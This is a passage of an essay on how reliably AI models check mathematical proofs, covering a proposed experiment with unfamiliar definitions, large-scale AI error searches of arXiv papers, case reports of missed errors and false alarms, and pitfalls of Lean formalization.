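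The most important limitation is that none of these experiments uses a new mathematical concept. Li's renamed numbers are still numbers, Tao's definitions describe standard objects, and NDL is a notation for ordinary logic. The experiments test the two milder grades of unfamiliarity but not new objects with no literature, which are common in agent foundations.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer in some ways. The researchers made one rule wrong in a formal model of a game. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the faulty model, a Lean proof that was valid under the model's rules, and access to the game itself, and asked it to find the error. The rules are specific to the game and the error is seeded. But the error is in the definitions, whereas a referee usually takes the definitions as given and looks for a mistake in the proof. A referee of a new theory also has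 no game to check the rules against.

No published experiment appears to compare how often models miss errors or raise false alarms in the same proofs under new and familiar definitions. The well-known tests of proof checking do not include this comparison, but a small or very recent study that does may exist.

### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would write each valid proof in a familiar and an unfamiliar form, then make a copy of each form with one deliberate error. A model would referee each version in a fresh conversation so it could not compare them. The unfamiliar forms would cover all three grades: new names, equivalent definitions and new objects. New objects have no exact familiar counterparts, so researchers would have to match proofs about them to familiar proofs of similar length and structure.

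The most informative part would be a set of steps that are valid under only one of the two meanings, the familiar or the given. Lower expectations provide examples of both kinds. E is the ordinary expectation under one known distribution in the familiar form, and the smallest expectation over all distributions in the unfamiliar form. The payoff min(f, g) equals the smaller of f and g in each outcome.

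| Step | Familiar meaning | Given meaning | Result if the referee uses the familiar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[f + c] = E[f] + c | True | True | Correct acceptance |
| E[f + g] = E[f] + E[g] | True | False | Missed error |
| E[min(f, g)] = the smaller of E[f] and E[g] | False | True | False alarm |
| E[f + c] = E[f] − c, with c = 1 | False | False | Correct rejection |

Under the usual meaning of expectation, the third step fails for a fair coin if f is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and g is the reverse. Each has expectation ½, but min(f, g) is always 0. Under the given definition, E[f] is the lowest value of f. The step is then valid, because the lowest value of min(f, g) is the smaller of the lowest values of f and g.

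These steps would distinguish between two explanations that existing tests do not separate. If unfamiliar definitions make proofs harder to follow, mistakes should increase on all four kinds of step. If models replace the given definition with the familiar one, mistakes should increase mainly on the second and third. Shorter modules might help a model that has trouble following the proof, but if the model is substituting a definition, it might help more for the author to rename the object.

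Several controls would make the result easier to interpret. The familiar version should be as long as the unfamiliar one and spell out its definitions, because TaoBench's hardest exercises came with the most additional text. Some versions should use the same new definition under a familiar name, a neutral name and a random string, which would test Li's suggestion about misleading fragments. Each model should answer a few direct questions about the definition, to show whether it misunderstood the definition or failed to apply it. Running the same referee several times on each proof would show whether it makes the same mistakes each time.

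The researchers could verify the valid proofs in Lean and supply a counterexample for every false step. As in the First Proof tests, a rejection should count as fully correct only if the referee identifies the false step and gives the right reason. Specialists and mathematicians from other fields should also referee a sample, because people may do worse with unfamiliar definitions too. The definitions would have to be new and unpublished, because future models might otherwise learn them in training.

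The sample would need to be much larger than in the First Proof tests, which had at most 13 flawed proofs. Researchers would need roughly 140 flawed proofs in each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors missed from 20% to 35%, at the 5% significance level, if they treated the two groups as independent. Pairing the proofs could reduce that number.

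## Observation: models checking the published literature

Controlled tests use papers already known to contain errors. Since late 2025, several groups have also run models on papers whose errors nobody had listed in advance, sometimes thousands at a time. This is closer to how people use models. Someone who understands a paper can check each objection afterwards and calculate the model's precision, but this doesn't reveal the errors the model missed.

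### Searching for false theorems

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger summarizes an October 2026 study that he and four colleagues ran for MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded for severity, though Gehrunger does not say whether by people or a model.

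| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Nearly two thirds of the older papers contained a theorem that fails as written, but fewer than one in ten of those failures were major.

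Lower expectations give an example of an edge case. Suppose an author states that some distribution in C always attains the smallest expectation E_C[f]. This is true for the coin whose probability of heads, p, can be anything from 0 to 1. But if C excludes the two endpoints, the expectation of (1, 0) can get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so no distribution in C attains the minimum. An author who had only sets with endpoints in mind would only need to add a few words. Of the flagged older papers, 57% had a real error if edge cases count as false alarms, and all of them did if edge cases count as errors and the verification was sound.

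Only two of the 137 newer papers had a major error. The old rate would give about eight, and would give two or fewer only about 1% of the time, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. In those two months, over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI, and many colleagues have told him they check their drafts this way. He also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-generated arguments.

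If authors are fixing their errors, the literature is getting better, but it may only look better if models overlook each other's errors. The figures fit the first explanation slightly better, because major errors fell by three quarters and edge cases by only about a fifth. An author who reads an AI report will presumably repair a false theorem but may leave a harmless gap in the wording. Asking the authors which papers they had checked with AI would be a more direct test.

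### Five flags out of five

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports a much smaller check, in which he used AI over several months to examine a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. Some involved counterexamples to stated theorems.

One of the five was his own 2023 paper on symmetry-preserving maps of finite sets. He had long wondered whether a calculation in its last section was right. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of some of these maps, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. His co-author had independently pointed out the same problem a few months earlier.

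Five correct flags out of five is encouraging but weak evidence of high precision. If only 55% of such flags were right, all five would still be correct about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also chose papers in fields he knows, which made the flags easier to judge. He says he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

### What counterexamples leave out

Both checks benefit from how quickly a concrete objection can be tested. Castillo-Ramirez can verify in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A model can still propose a bad counterexample, but someone who works through it will find the mistake. The remaining disagreements are mostly about what the author meant, which is why the MathArena study needed a class for edge cases.

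Looking for a counterexample can also make a model less likely to accept a false claim. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* describes a paper on Banach spaces that contained a false claim about certain maps. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim in a single call. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), a more elaborate reviewing system that uses the same model, constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

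But searching for counterexamples to a theorem can't expose a bad proof if the theorem is true. Suppose an author claims that if E_C[f] and E_C[g] are both at least 0, then so is E_C[f+g]. This is true, because E_C[f+g] is never less than E_C[f] + E_C[g]. If the author's proof says that the two are always equal, the proof is wrong, even though the theorem has no counterexample. To find the error, the model would have to test the equation in the proof, which fails for f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). Theorem 17 seems to be an actual example. Castillo-Ramirez learned of the error because he had asked the model to check the paper, not just to refute its theorems.

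Such errors matter even when the theorem survives, since another author may reuse the faulty step in a proof where it invalidates the result. A search limited to main theorems, like MathArena's, will also miss false lemmas that do not make the main theorem false. And for some false theorems, every counterexample is very hard to construct.

### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

Castillo-Ramirez considers formalizing every paper too slow and expensive, but Google DeepMind has begun formalizing papers on a large scale with AI. According to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, DeepMind's Formal Papers project used Gemini 4 to rewrite in Lean the definitions, theorems and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers, most of them from arXiv. The project produced nearly 240,000 Lean files.

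When Gemini could not prove the formal version of a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample instead and gave it to Lean to check. The project lists successful cases under "Refuted Key Results", and 1,109 papers have such an entry. The total is 25,031 papers according to *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a news item by a reader of the Czech site Root.cz who signs as miho, and 28,000 according to 新智元. Either way, about 4% of the papers have a main result listed as refuted. According to miho, 75% have lesser remarks, such as differences in wording.

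A counterexample that Lean accepts refutes the formal statement, but Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* site warns that matching that statement to the paper's own is still experimental and needs human checking. As miho points out, Gemini may also have overlooked a condition or worked from an old version of the paper. 新智元 found that the project's records mark papers as reviewed by an AI agent and their authors as not yet contacted. So the 1,109 entries are machine-checked objections, and the number of confirmed errors among them is unknown.

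The known examples vary a lot in seriousness. A paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. Gemini gave a function that keeps falling towards 0 without reaching it. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected results. In a 2025 paper on ergodic theorems, which concern long-run averages, Gemini reported a case where averages that should approach 1 have a real part that stays at one half. The disputed claim also appears in the journal version. Gemini proposed a repair for this problem but not for several others it reported in the paper.

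This 4% and MathArena's 6% measure different things, because a "refuted key result" can have a simple repair, as in the Bayesian paper, and such an error would probably count as minor or an edge case in MathArena.

### Feedback to authors before submission

Authors can judge objections to their own papers better than most readers, and two conferences have collected their opinions. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors submitting to STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, in November 2025, and to those submitting to ICML, a large machine learning conference, in January 2026. Only the authors received the reports. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that STOC authors had opted in over 80% of submitted papers by the end of the trial.

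*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's team tried from the start to limit false alarms in the STOC reports. Simply asking a model to check a proof often led to superficial reviews or invented problems, so the team prompted the model to write a review, recheck every derivation and every error it had claimed, and revise the review. The model then criticized and revised its work a second time.

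The table shows the authors' ratings of the results, as reported in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. "Grounded" means factual, and a theory gap counts as substantive if it took more than an hour to fix.

| Survey answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 93% | 91% |
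| Feedback mostly or all grounded | 56% | 65% |
| PAT found substantive theory gaps | 12% | 35% |

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives a lower helpfulness figure for ICML, 73%, based on 869 responses. It also explains that the 35% refers only to authors whose papers contained theory.

The most interesting result here is that 93% of the respondents at STOC found the feedback helpful, but only 56% thought that most of it was factual. Authors will put up with many bad objections if one saves the paper. One author reported that PAT had found a simple bug the team had missed for months, and that the fix added seven or eight pages of technical material.

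These percentages count authors, so they don't measure PAT's precision. An author who calls the feedback "mostly grounded" may have received several false alarms, and other authors may have received some correct objections. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the three problems authors reported most often. Google's team says it has dealt with the other two, outdated knowledge and trouble reading PDF files, but is still working on the false claims.

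The surveys may also make the tool look better than it is. ICML received 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, and authors who got a useful report were perhaps more likely to reply. On the other hand, an author who wrongly believes a proof is correct may dismiss a valid objection as a hallucination. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR, two other machine learning conferences, have since offered PAT to their authors. ICML did not show the feedback to reviewers, and NeurIPS does not either, so reviewers cannot check whether authors judged the objections correctly.

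Both trials used versions of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is now well behind the best models, but its weaknesses are still relevant to new formalisms. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report that it sometimes struggled with complex notation, and that authors coped because they knew enough to recognize hallucinations. Someone who asks a model to check a proof in a formalism they barely know would find hallucinations much harder to recognize.

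### How many errors did the models miss?

None of these projects can answer this, however many papers they cover. If a search raises no false alarms, the share of papers it flags is ds, where s is the share of papers with a major error and d is the share of those papers that the search detects. MathArena's 6% could mean that 6% of papers have a major error and GPT-6.1 Sol found them all, that 12% do and it found half, or that 30% do and it found a fifth.

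The later figure of 1.5% has the same problem. Major errors may have become four times rarer, the model may have become four times less likely to find them, or both may have changed. Checking more papers would give a more precise estimate of the product ds, but it wouldn't separate the two factors.

Controlled tests can give a rough value for d. In BrokenArXiv, the test built from claims that later papers refuted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80% in October. An answer that admits failure earns two thirds of the points, so the model identified between 40% and 80% of the false claims as false. The lower figure applies if it admitted failure on all the rest. But models taking BrokenArXiv are asked for a proof, and a model told to look for a counterexample might do better. The test's claims may also be easier or harder to refute than the false theorems in ordinary papers.

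Another way to estimate the total number of errors is to have two referees check the same papers separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, including 10 of the first referee's 30. The second referee has then caught a third of the errors the first one found. If it also catches a third of the errors the first one missed, its 20 finds are a third of the total, which must be about 60. Biologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way.

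This calculation assumes that the referees err independently. If both tend to find the same easy errors, they overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. With 16 errors in common instead of 10, the estimate would be about 38. Since strong models share many of their mistakes, comparing two of them would probably give only a minimum, but it would still be worth doing. MathArena and Google DeepMind used different companies' models, and both covered arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026, so the comparison could begin with any papers in both collections.

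### Papers with unusual definitions

The published figures do not separate papers with unusual definitions from the rest. Gehrunger gives one set of percentages for all fields, and the conference surveys report no results by type of paper. Most arXiv papers belong to established fields, so papers built on a new formalism are probably a small minority and would hardly affect the averages. Castillo-Ramirez's example concerns group actions, a standard part of algebra.

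One entry in Formal Papers comes closer. It covers a paper at ICALP 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, that extends a system of proof rules and claims that the larger system has greater computational power. According to miho, the automatic report disputes three of the paper's claims on the grounds that the added rule already follows from the original ones, so the extension adds nothing. The report offers no repair. If it is right, the error is serious. But whether one rule follows from others depends on their exact wording, so a small mistake in translating any of them into Lean could make the new rule redundant.

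Formal Papers could also provide the missing breakdown. To translate a paper, Gemini has to write out any definitions that Mathlib lacks, so researchers could sort the papers by how many such definitions each one needed, much as Taylor and colleagues did with Tao's exercises. If the papers with many new definitions had a higher rate of refuted results, it may be because authors make more errors when they work with new definitions, or because Gemini translates them less accurately. Experts would have to check a sample of the objections in each group to tell which.

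## Case reports: errors that AI review missed and alarms that were false

Case reports can show how an error gets past a referee or how a mistaken objection comes to look convincing, which percentages can't. Four episodes from the second half of 2026 have a public record that runs from the first claim to the correction. In all four, AI systems wrote the proofs or did most of the work on them.

### Two gaps that AI reviewers passed

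Enomoto (2026) ends *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* with an account of how he and several AI models produced the paper. The paper studies modules, which generalize vector spaces, over algebras that have only finitely many indecomposable modules. These are the basic modules, and every finite-dimensional module is a sum of copies of them. Enomoto counts two kinds of families of modules, those that contain every quotient of their members and those that contain every submodule. The size of a family is the number of indecomposable modules in it, and he conjectures that the two kinds have equally many families of each size. In one example with three indecomposable modules, each kind has 1, 2, 2 and 1 families of sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3.

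Claude Fable 5 first guessed that there are as many quotient-closed families containing i indecomposable modules as there are submodule-closed families omitting i of them. The small example fits that guess too, but GPT-5.5 quickly found a counterexample elsewhere. Fable 5 then proposed the present conjecture. Computer checks found no exception, even for an algebra with 140 indecomposable modules and about 6.4 billion quotient-closed families. The paper proves the conjecture for several classes of algebras, and for the five smallest and five largest sizes of family.

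The errors were in the original proofs for sizes three and four. Fable 5 had written the size-three proof, and GPT-5.6-Sol had worked out the size-four case. Both models and Claude Opus 5 repeatedly reviewed the manuscript. On July 31, Enomoto asked GPT-5.6-Sol to rewrite the paper in Lean. A day later, that work exposed gaps in both proofs that several independent AI reviews had missed. GPT-5.6-Sol then repaired the arguments and their Lean versions.

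A single example had refuted the first guess. The theorem is true for sizes three and four, so searching for counterexamples to it would not have exposed these gaps.

GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the manuscript's regular reviewers and also did the formalization, so a lack of mathematical ability probably doesn't explain the miss. More likely, it missed the error in review because reading a proof is a different task from formalizing it. Naik and colleagues saw models notice a missing justification, make one up and accept the proof. In Lean, a model has to write out any justification it makes up, and the kernel rejects it if it doesn't work.

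Several good reviews can all miss the same gap, so the episode doesn't show that the reviews were bad. Enomoto does not say how many reviews there were, or how many real errors and false alarms they reported.

By August 7, after running day and night for eight days, GPT-5.6-Sol had formalized almost the whole paper in Lean. On August 9, Enomoto's project checked the formalization against the manuscript and found that the proofs of two parts of the main theorem used extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions.

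The lower expectation gives a simple example of this kind of mistake. The equation E_C[f+g] = E_C[f] + E_C[g] is false in general but true if the same distribution is the worst case for both f and g. Lean would accept a correct proof that assumes this condition. Someone who knew only that the file compiled might think it proved the general equation. Enomoto's project removed its extra hypotheses and finished the formalization the next day.

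### One sign error, three withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting an internal model's progress on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

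Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for frontier research. With the withdrawals, that makes 17 known problems, or about 2% of the manuscripts. This is a minimum, because four days is very little time to read 722 papers.

This case is weaker evidence about AI referees than Enomoto's, because it is not clear what checks, if any, missed the error in the three manuscripts. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Lean would normally reject an argument broken by a sign error, so the withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete certificate.

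The more useful lesson is that a referee who received one of the two dependent manuscripts could have checked every line of its own reasoning, found no errors, and still accepted an unproved theorem. The same release contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

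The situation is very different for a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The paper proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof has a Lean certificate, and the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A reader can therefore see what Lean has certified without reading the 199 pages. A theorem in a new formalism rarely has such a short statement, because the statement must also include the new definitions.

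Papers in a new formalism also tend to rely on lemmas from earlier papers. If an early paper on infra-Bayesianism wrongly stated that adding a constant to a payoff always raises its value by that constant, every later paper that cited the rule could be wrong without containing any new mistake.

### A counterexample to a misread formula

OpenAI published an earlier collection, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, on August 1. Its sixth chapter is about games in which two players share an entangled quantum state but cannot communicate, and each must answer a question. The chapter proves that if no strategy is certain to win one round, the chance of winning all n rounds played at once falls exponentially as n grows.

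In *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) checked this chapter. The first version of their note reported an error in an early lemma and gave a counterexample. They withdrew the claim on August 25 because the lemma and its proof were correct.

The lemma builds up a set D of rounds, starting from the empty set.

1. Assume that the players have won every round in D, and work out the average chance of losing one of the other rounds.
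2. If this average is above a threshold δ, at least one of those rounds has a chance of losing above δ. Add that round to D.
3. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning every round in D by less than 1 − δ. That chance can never fall below the chance of winning all n rounds, so the procedure has to stop.

With δ = 10% and a 50% chance of winning every round, for example, it stops after adding at most six rounds.

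In the proof, W means winning a round and W with a bar over it means losing. Sienicki and Sienicki had worked from text extracted from the PDF by software that dropped the bar. In their copy, the procedure continued whenever the average chance of *winning* was above δ, which does not fit the next step of the proof.

The counterexample had two rounds that the players always win or lose together, with a 95% chance of winning, and δ = 10%. The misread procedure continues because the average chance of winning is above 10%, but it has no round to add because the chance of losing either round is only 5%. The correct formula uses the average chance of losing, which is below 10%, so the procedure correctly stops at once.

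This case is a problem for anyone who relies on counterexamples to expose false alarms, because the counterexample was explicit and its arithmetic was right. An author who checked only the calculation would have accepted the objection. Sienicki and Sienicki found the mistake only when they went back to the typeset page. They now recommend checking that page against the source file and any formal code whenever an objection depends on a bar, hat, prime or inequality sign.

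In a familiar field, a reader might have guessed what had happened, because the garbled condition contradicted the next line and replacing "winning" with "losing" fixed it. This is harder to guess when the notation is new. Many authors write the lower expectation as an underlined E, and the upper expectation, the largest over the set of distributions, as an E with a bar above it. For the payoff (1, 0) and the coin of unknown bias, the lower expectation is 0 and the upper expectation is 1. If the lines disappear, the two quantities look the same. Models face this problem too, since authors reported that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had difficulty reading PDF files.

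Sienicki and Sienicki then checked other parts of the chapter and found no error. The proof conditions on an event that may be very rare, and dividing by its small probability could have ruined the exponential bound, but the construction cancels that factor. They also found no obvious weakening of the main theorem in OpenAI's Lean version. They call these checks selective and do not certify the whole proof.

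The chapter's presentation makes it harder to decide what to check. Yuen, who proved the earlier and weaker general bound, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the write-up explains routine setup at length and then introduces the crucial idea "without any fuss or fanfare" in Section 4. Referees who concentrate on the key steps, as Greiffenhagen's editors described, first have to recognize them. The first version of the audit concentrated on an early lemma of a well-known type, and a non-specialist reader has little reason to look elsewhere.

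Sienicki and Sienicki also organized a wider review of the collection. By August 27 it included 18 assessments of individual chapters, covering all ten, and no confirmed substantive error in a main result remained unresolved. They warn that the 18 assessments did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers, and that people have not independently reproduced all ten proofs. They say the eighth chapter most needs further work.

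### Connes' rigidity conjecture

The fourth chapter of the same collection led to a more serious dispute, over a problem about groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as shifts or rotations, that one can combine and undo. From any countable group G one can construct an algebra of operators, L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups sometimes have the same algebra. For example, addition modulo 4 and addition of pairs of bits give two different groups with four elements each, but the algebra of both is four copies of the complex numbers.

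Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that has infinite conjugacy classes (ICC) and Kazhdan's property (T), the two conditions given in MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*. A group is ICC if every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for all h in the group. Property (T) is a rigidity condition. Roughly, if the group acts by rotations on a possibly infinite-dimensional space and almost fixes some vector, then it exactly fixes some nonzero vector.

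OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing different groups that have both properties and the same algebra. *ICC Property (T) Groups Without W\*-Superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains how the basic pair works. Each group combines the same group H with a commutative group, D₁ or D₂. In D₁, adding any element to itself gives zero, whereas D₂ has elements that give zero only when four copies are added together. The identity is the only element of finite order in H, so this difference carries over to the full groups. Their algebras are still the same, for much the same reason as in the example with four elements.

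OpenAI published about 37,000 lines of Lean code for this result. The next day, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas posted a paper arguing that the disproof fails. 梦晨 (2026) summarizes the argument in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*. Nielsen claimed that one of the groups is not ICC and lacks property (T), and suggested three ways the code could still have passed Lean's check. The code might define property (T) incorrectly, prove something about part of the group and attribute it to the whole, or use a different group from the one in the written explanation.

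Nielsen asked the right questions about the formal proof and checked them in detail. He made a table matching mathematical objects to line numbers in the code, and traced the proof of the ICC property (every element other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates) from line 31,430 to line 31,610. He objected that its lemmas concern a dual object rather than the original group, and so do not directly cover some central elements. A central element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself, and a group with a central element other than the identity is therefore not ICC.

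Nielsen wrote his two objections in Lean as well. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon in September, they compiled with "zero errors and zero sorry", and the conjecture remains open. "Sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### Where the objection fails

That conclusion is wrong, because there are other counterexamples. Zhou found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's two groups are explicit, and the paper proves that both are ICC and have property (T). A third counterexample appears in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a note on Anthropic's website.

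Other counterexamples show that the conjecture is false, but they don't prove that OpenAI's groups are counterexamples too. However, Zhou, who compares OpenAI's construction in detail with the new one, describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). MathWorld also treats OpenAI's disproof as valid.

The objection to one of the groups can also be right only if there is a second error, either in the proof about the other group or in the proof that the two groups have the same algebra. The note on Anthropic's website cites two older theorems, which imply that a group's algebra determines whether the group is ICC and, if it is, whether it has property (T). Nielsen rejected one group but, according to 梦晨, did not establish whether the other is ICC, and accepted that OpenAI's lemmas might well prove that it is. If they do, the rejected group must also be ICC, unless the two algebras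 are different.

The note's own example shows how easily someone can confuse a property of a part with a property of the whole. Its first group consists of the maps that multiply a vector of four integers by a matrix in the group Sp₄(ℤ) and then add another such vector. Sp₄(ℤ) is not ICC because one of its matrices, which turns x into −x, is central, meaning that it commutes with all the others.

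The sign change is no longer central once the shifts are included. Shifting by −m, changing the sign and then shifting by m turns x into 2m − x. Each m gives a different map, so the sign change has infinitely many conjugates. The note proves that every other non-identity element does too, so the full group is ICC. Someone who found the central matrix and stopped there could write a correct Lean proof that Sp₄(ℤ) is not ICC, but that proof would not refute the theorem about the full group.

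Something similar must have happened in the dispute over OpenAI's proof, although no published reply seems to identify exactly where. OpenAI's Lean theorem and Nielsen's Lean objections cannot both be about the same group under the same definitions, because together they would prove a contradiction. At least one is about something other than what its author intended, and the evidence points to the objections. According to the abstract, Nielsen formalized the objections "independently". An objection written in terms of OpenAI's own Lean definitions would have been much stronger, because anyone could have loaded both files and looked for the contradiction.

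Most people who heard about the dispute could not have worked this out. 梦晨's article appeared three days after OpenAI's announcement, under a headline saying that a mathematician had rejected the result within 24 hours. In it, 梦晨 admits that ordinary readers cannot follow the proofs. They know only that two sets of Lean files compile and that their authors draw opposite conclusions.

### What the cases have in common

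In three of the cases, the correction came from comparing the text with something else rather than rereading it. Enomoto's project checked the proofs in Lean, then compared the Lean version with the manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki compared their extracted text with the typeset page. In the dispute over Connes' conjecture, the best evidence comes from separate constructions and from theorems that OpenAI's groups have to satisfy. It is less clear how the October sign error was found.

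The false alarms were also more convincing than the usual vague complaint about rigor, because one came with a valid counterexample and the other with compiled code. The mathematics in each may well have been correct, but it was about the wrong formula or the wrong object. An author who receives such an objection should first check that it uses the paper's own definitions.

These cases can't show how often such failures happen. A missed error becomes public only if something else finds it, and people rarely write papers about AI reviews that were right. Enomoto's account gives no totals for the reviews. The October release gives the total number of manuscripts but doesn't include the AI referee reports on each one. Both false alarms come from papers that people published under their own names, so they can't be used to estimate how often models raise false alarms.

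None of the four cases involves a new formalism either. Modules, conjugacy classes and entangled games all have a large literature and many specialists. Zhou could provide a separate counterexample because others were already working on Connes' conjecture. The author of a new theory may be the only person who knows its definitions, in which case a mistaken objection or acceptance could stand much longer.

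## Formal verification: what a proof checker leaves to the referee

Some of these disputes would not arise if everyone worked in a proof assistant from the same definitions. With complementary formulas, models replaced the definition in the prompt with the textbook one. Lean's kernel cannot make that mistake, because "lower expectation" is only a label for whatever definition someone has typed in. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows logically from the definitions and from results already accepted, and it treats a new definition exactly like one that has been in Mathlib for years.

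The remaining risk is therefore that the theorem is misstated or that a new definition is wrong. An error in a new definition may go unnoticed because nobody has yet used the definition enough to run into odd results.

### One wrong symbol

Here are two attempts to define the lower expectation in Lean for the coin of unknown bias. The payoff is x on heads and y on tails, and p is the probability of heads.

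```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def lowerE (x y : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sSup {v : ℝ | ∀ p : ℝ, 0 ≤ p → p ≤ 1 → v ≤ p * x + (1 - p) * y}

noncomputable def lowerE_wrong (x y : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sSup {v : ℝ | ∃ p : ℝ, 0 ≤ p → p ≤ 1 → v ≤ p * x + (1 - p) * y}
```

In the first definition, the set in braces contains every number v that is at most the ordinary expectation for every p between 0 and 1. `sSup` returns the set's least upper bound, which is the smaller of x and y, as it should be. The second definition has ∃ ("for some") in place of ∀ ("for all"). Both compile because each set has a well-formed condition on a real number v, and `sSup` accepts any set of real numbers.

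The arrows mean "if ... then". The second condition therefore holds when some number p satisfies "if p is between 0 and 1, then v is at most the expectation". Choosing p = −1 works for every v, because −1 is not between 0 and 1 and an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The set therefore contains all real numbers and has no upper bound. Mathlib gives functions a value even where a textbook would leave them undefined, and it sets `sSup` of this set to 0, so every payoff has a "lower expectation" of 0.

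Under this definition, the false equation E_C[f+g] = E_C[f] + E_C[g] becomes 0 = 0 + 0, and Lean would certify it. An author who noticed the problem with the arrows might replace "if" with "and", which would give the upper expectation, the larger of x and y.

| Definition | Value of (1, 0) | Value of (6, 5) | Do sums always split? | Can constants be taken out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For all p (correct) | 0 | 5 | No | Yes |
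| For some p, with "if" | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| For some p, with "and" | 1 | 6 | No | Yes |

A referee who tested only the payoff (1, 0) would accept the second definition, and a referee who checked only the rule for constants would accept the third.

### Verified theorems that mislead

A misformalization is a formal statement or definition that compiles but does not mean what its author intended. *CAM-Bench* (2026) lists several ways this happens, such as leaving out an assumption, weakening the conclusion, changing a quantifier, or substituting a similar theorem that is easier to prove. One well-known case is Problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version that was weaker than the question Erdős intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that nobody noticed the difference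 until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

A vacuous theorem has hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. Lean accepts it because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. An early version expressed that N was the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no number below N be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 always counts as a period and the hypotheses contradicted each other.

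Some theorems are nearly vacuous. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem concerns a sequence of random changes. Each change should become known only when it happens, and should average zero given what is known beforehand. The first formal version also required each change to be known beforehand. A change that is already known equals its average given what is known, so the theorem covered only sequences in which every change is zero. The developers later corrected it.

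A hidden assumption is a condition that a result needs but its statement does not show. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers stated 50 theorems from a leading journal in Lean, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes. In seven of the papers, the models found missing assumptions without which the theorem was false. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and specialists presumably supply them without thinking. Formal code can hide assumptions too. As Qiu and colleagues point out, a condition that seems absent from a theorem may be part of a definition in another file.

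### How often models get definitions right

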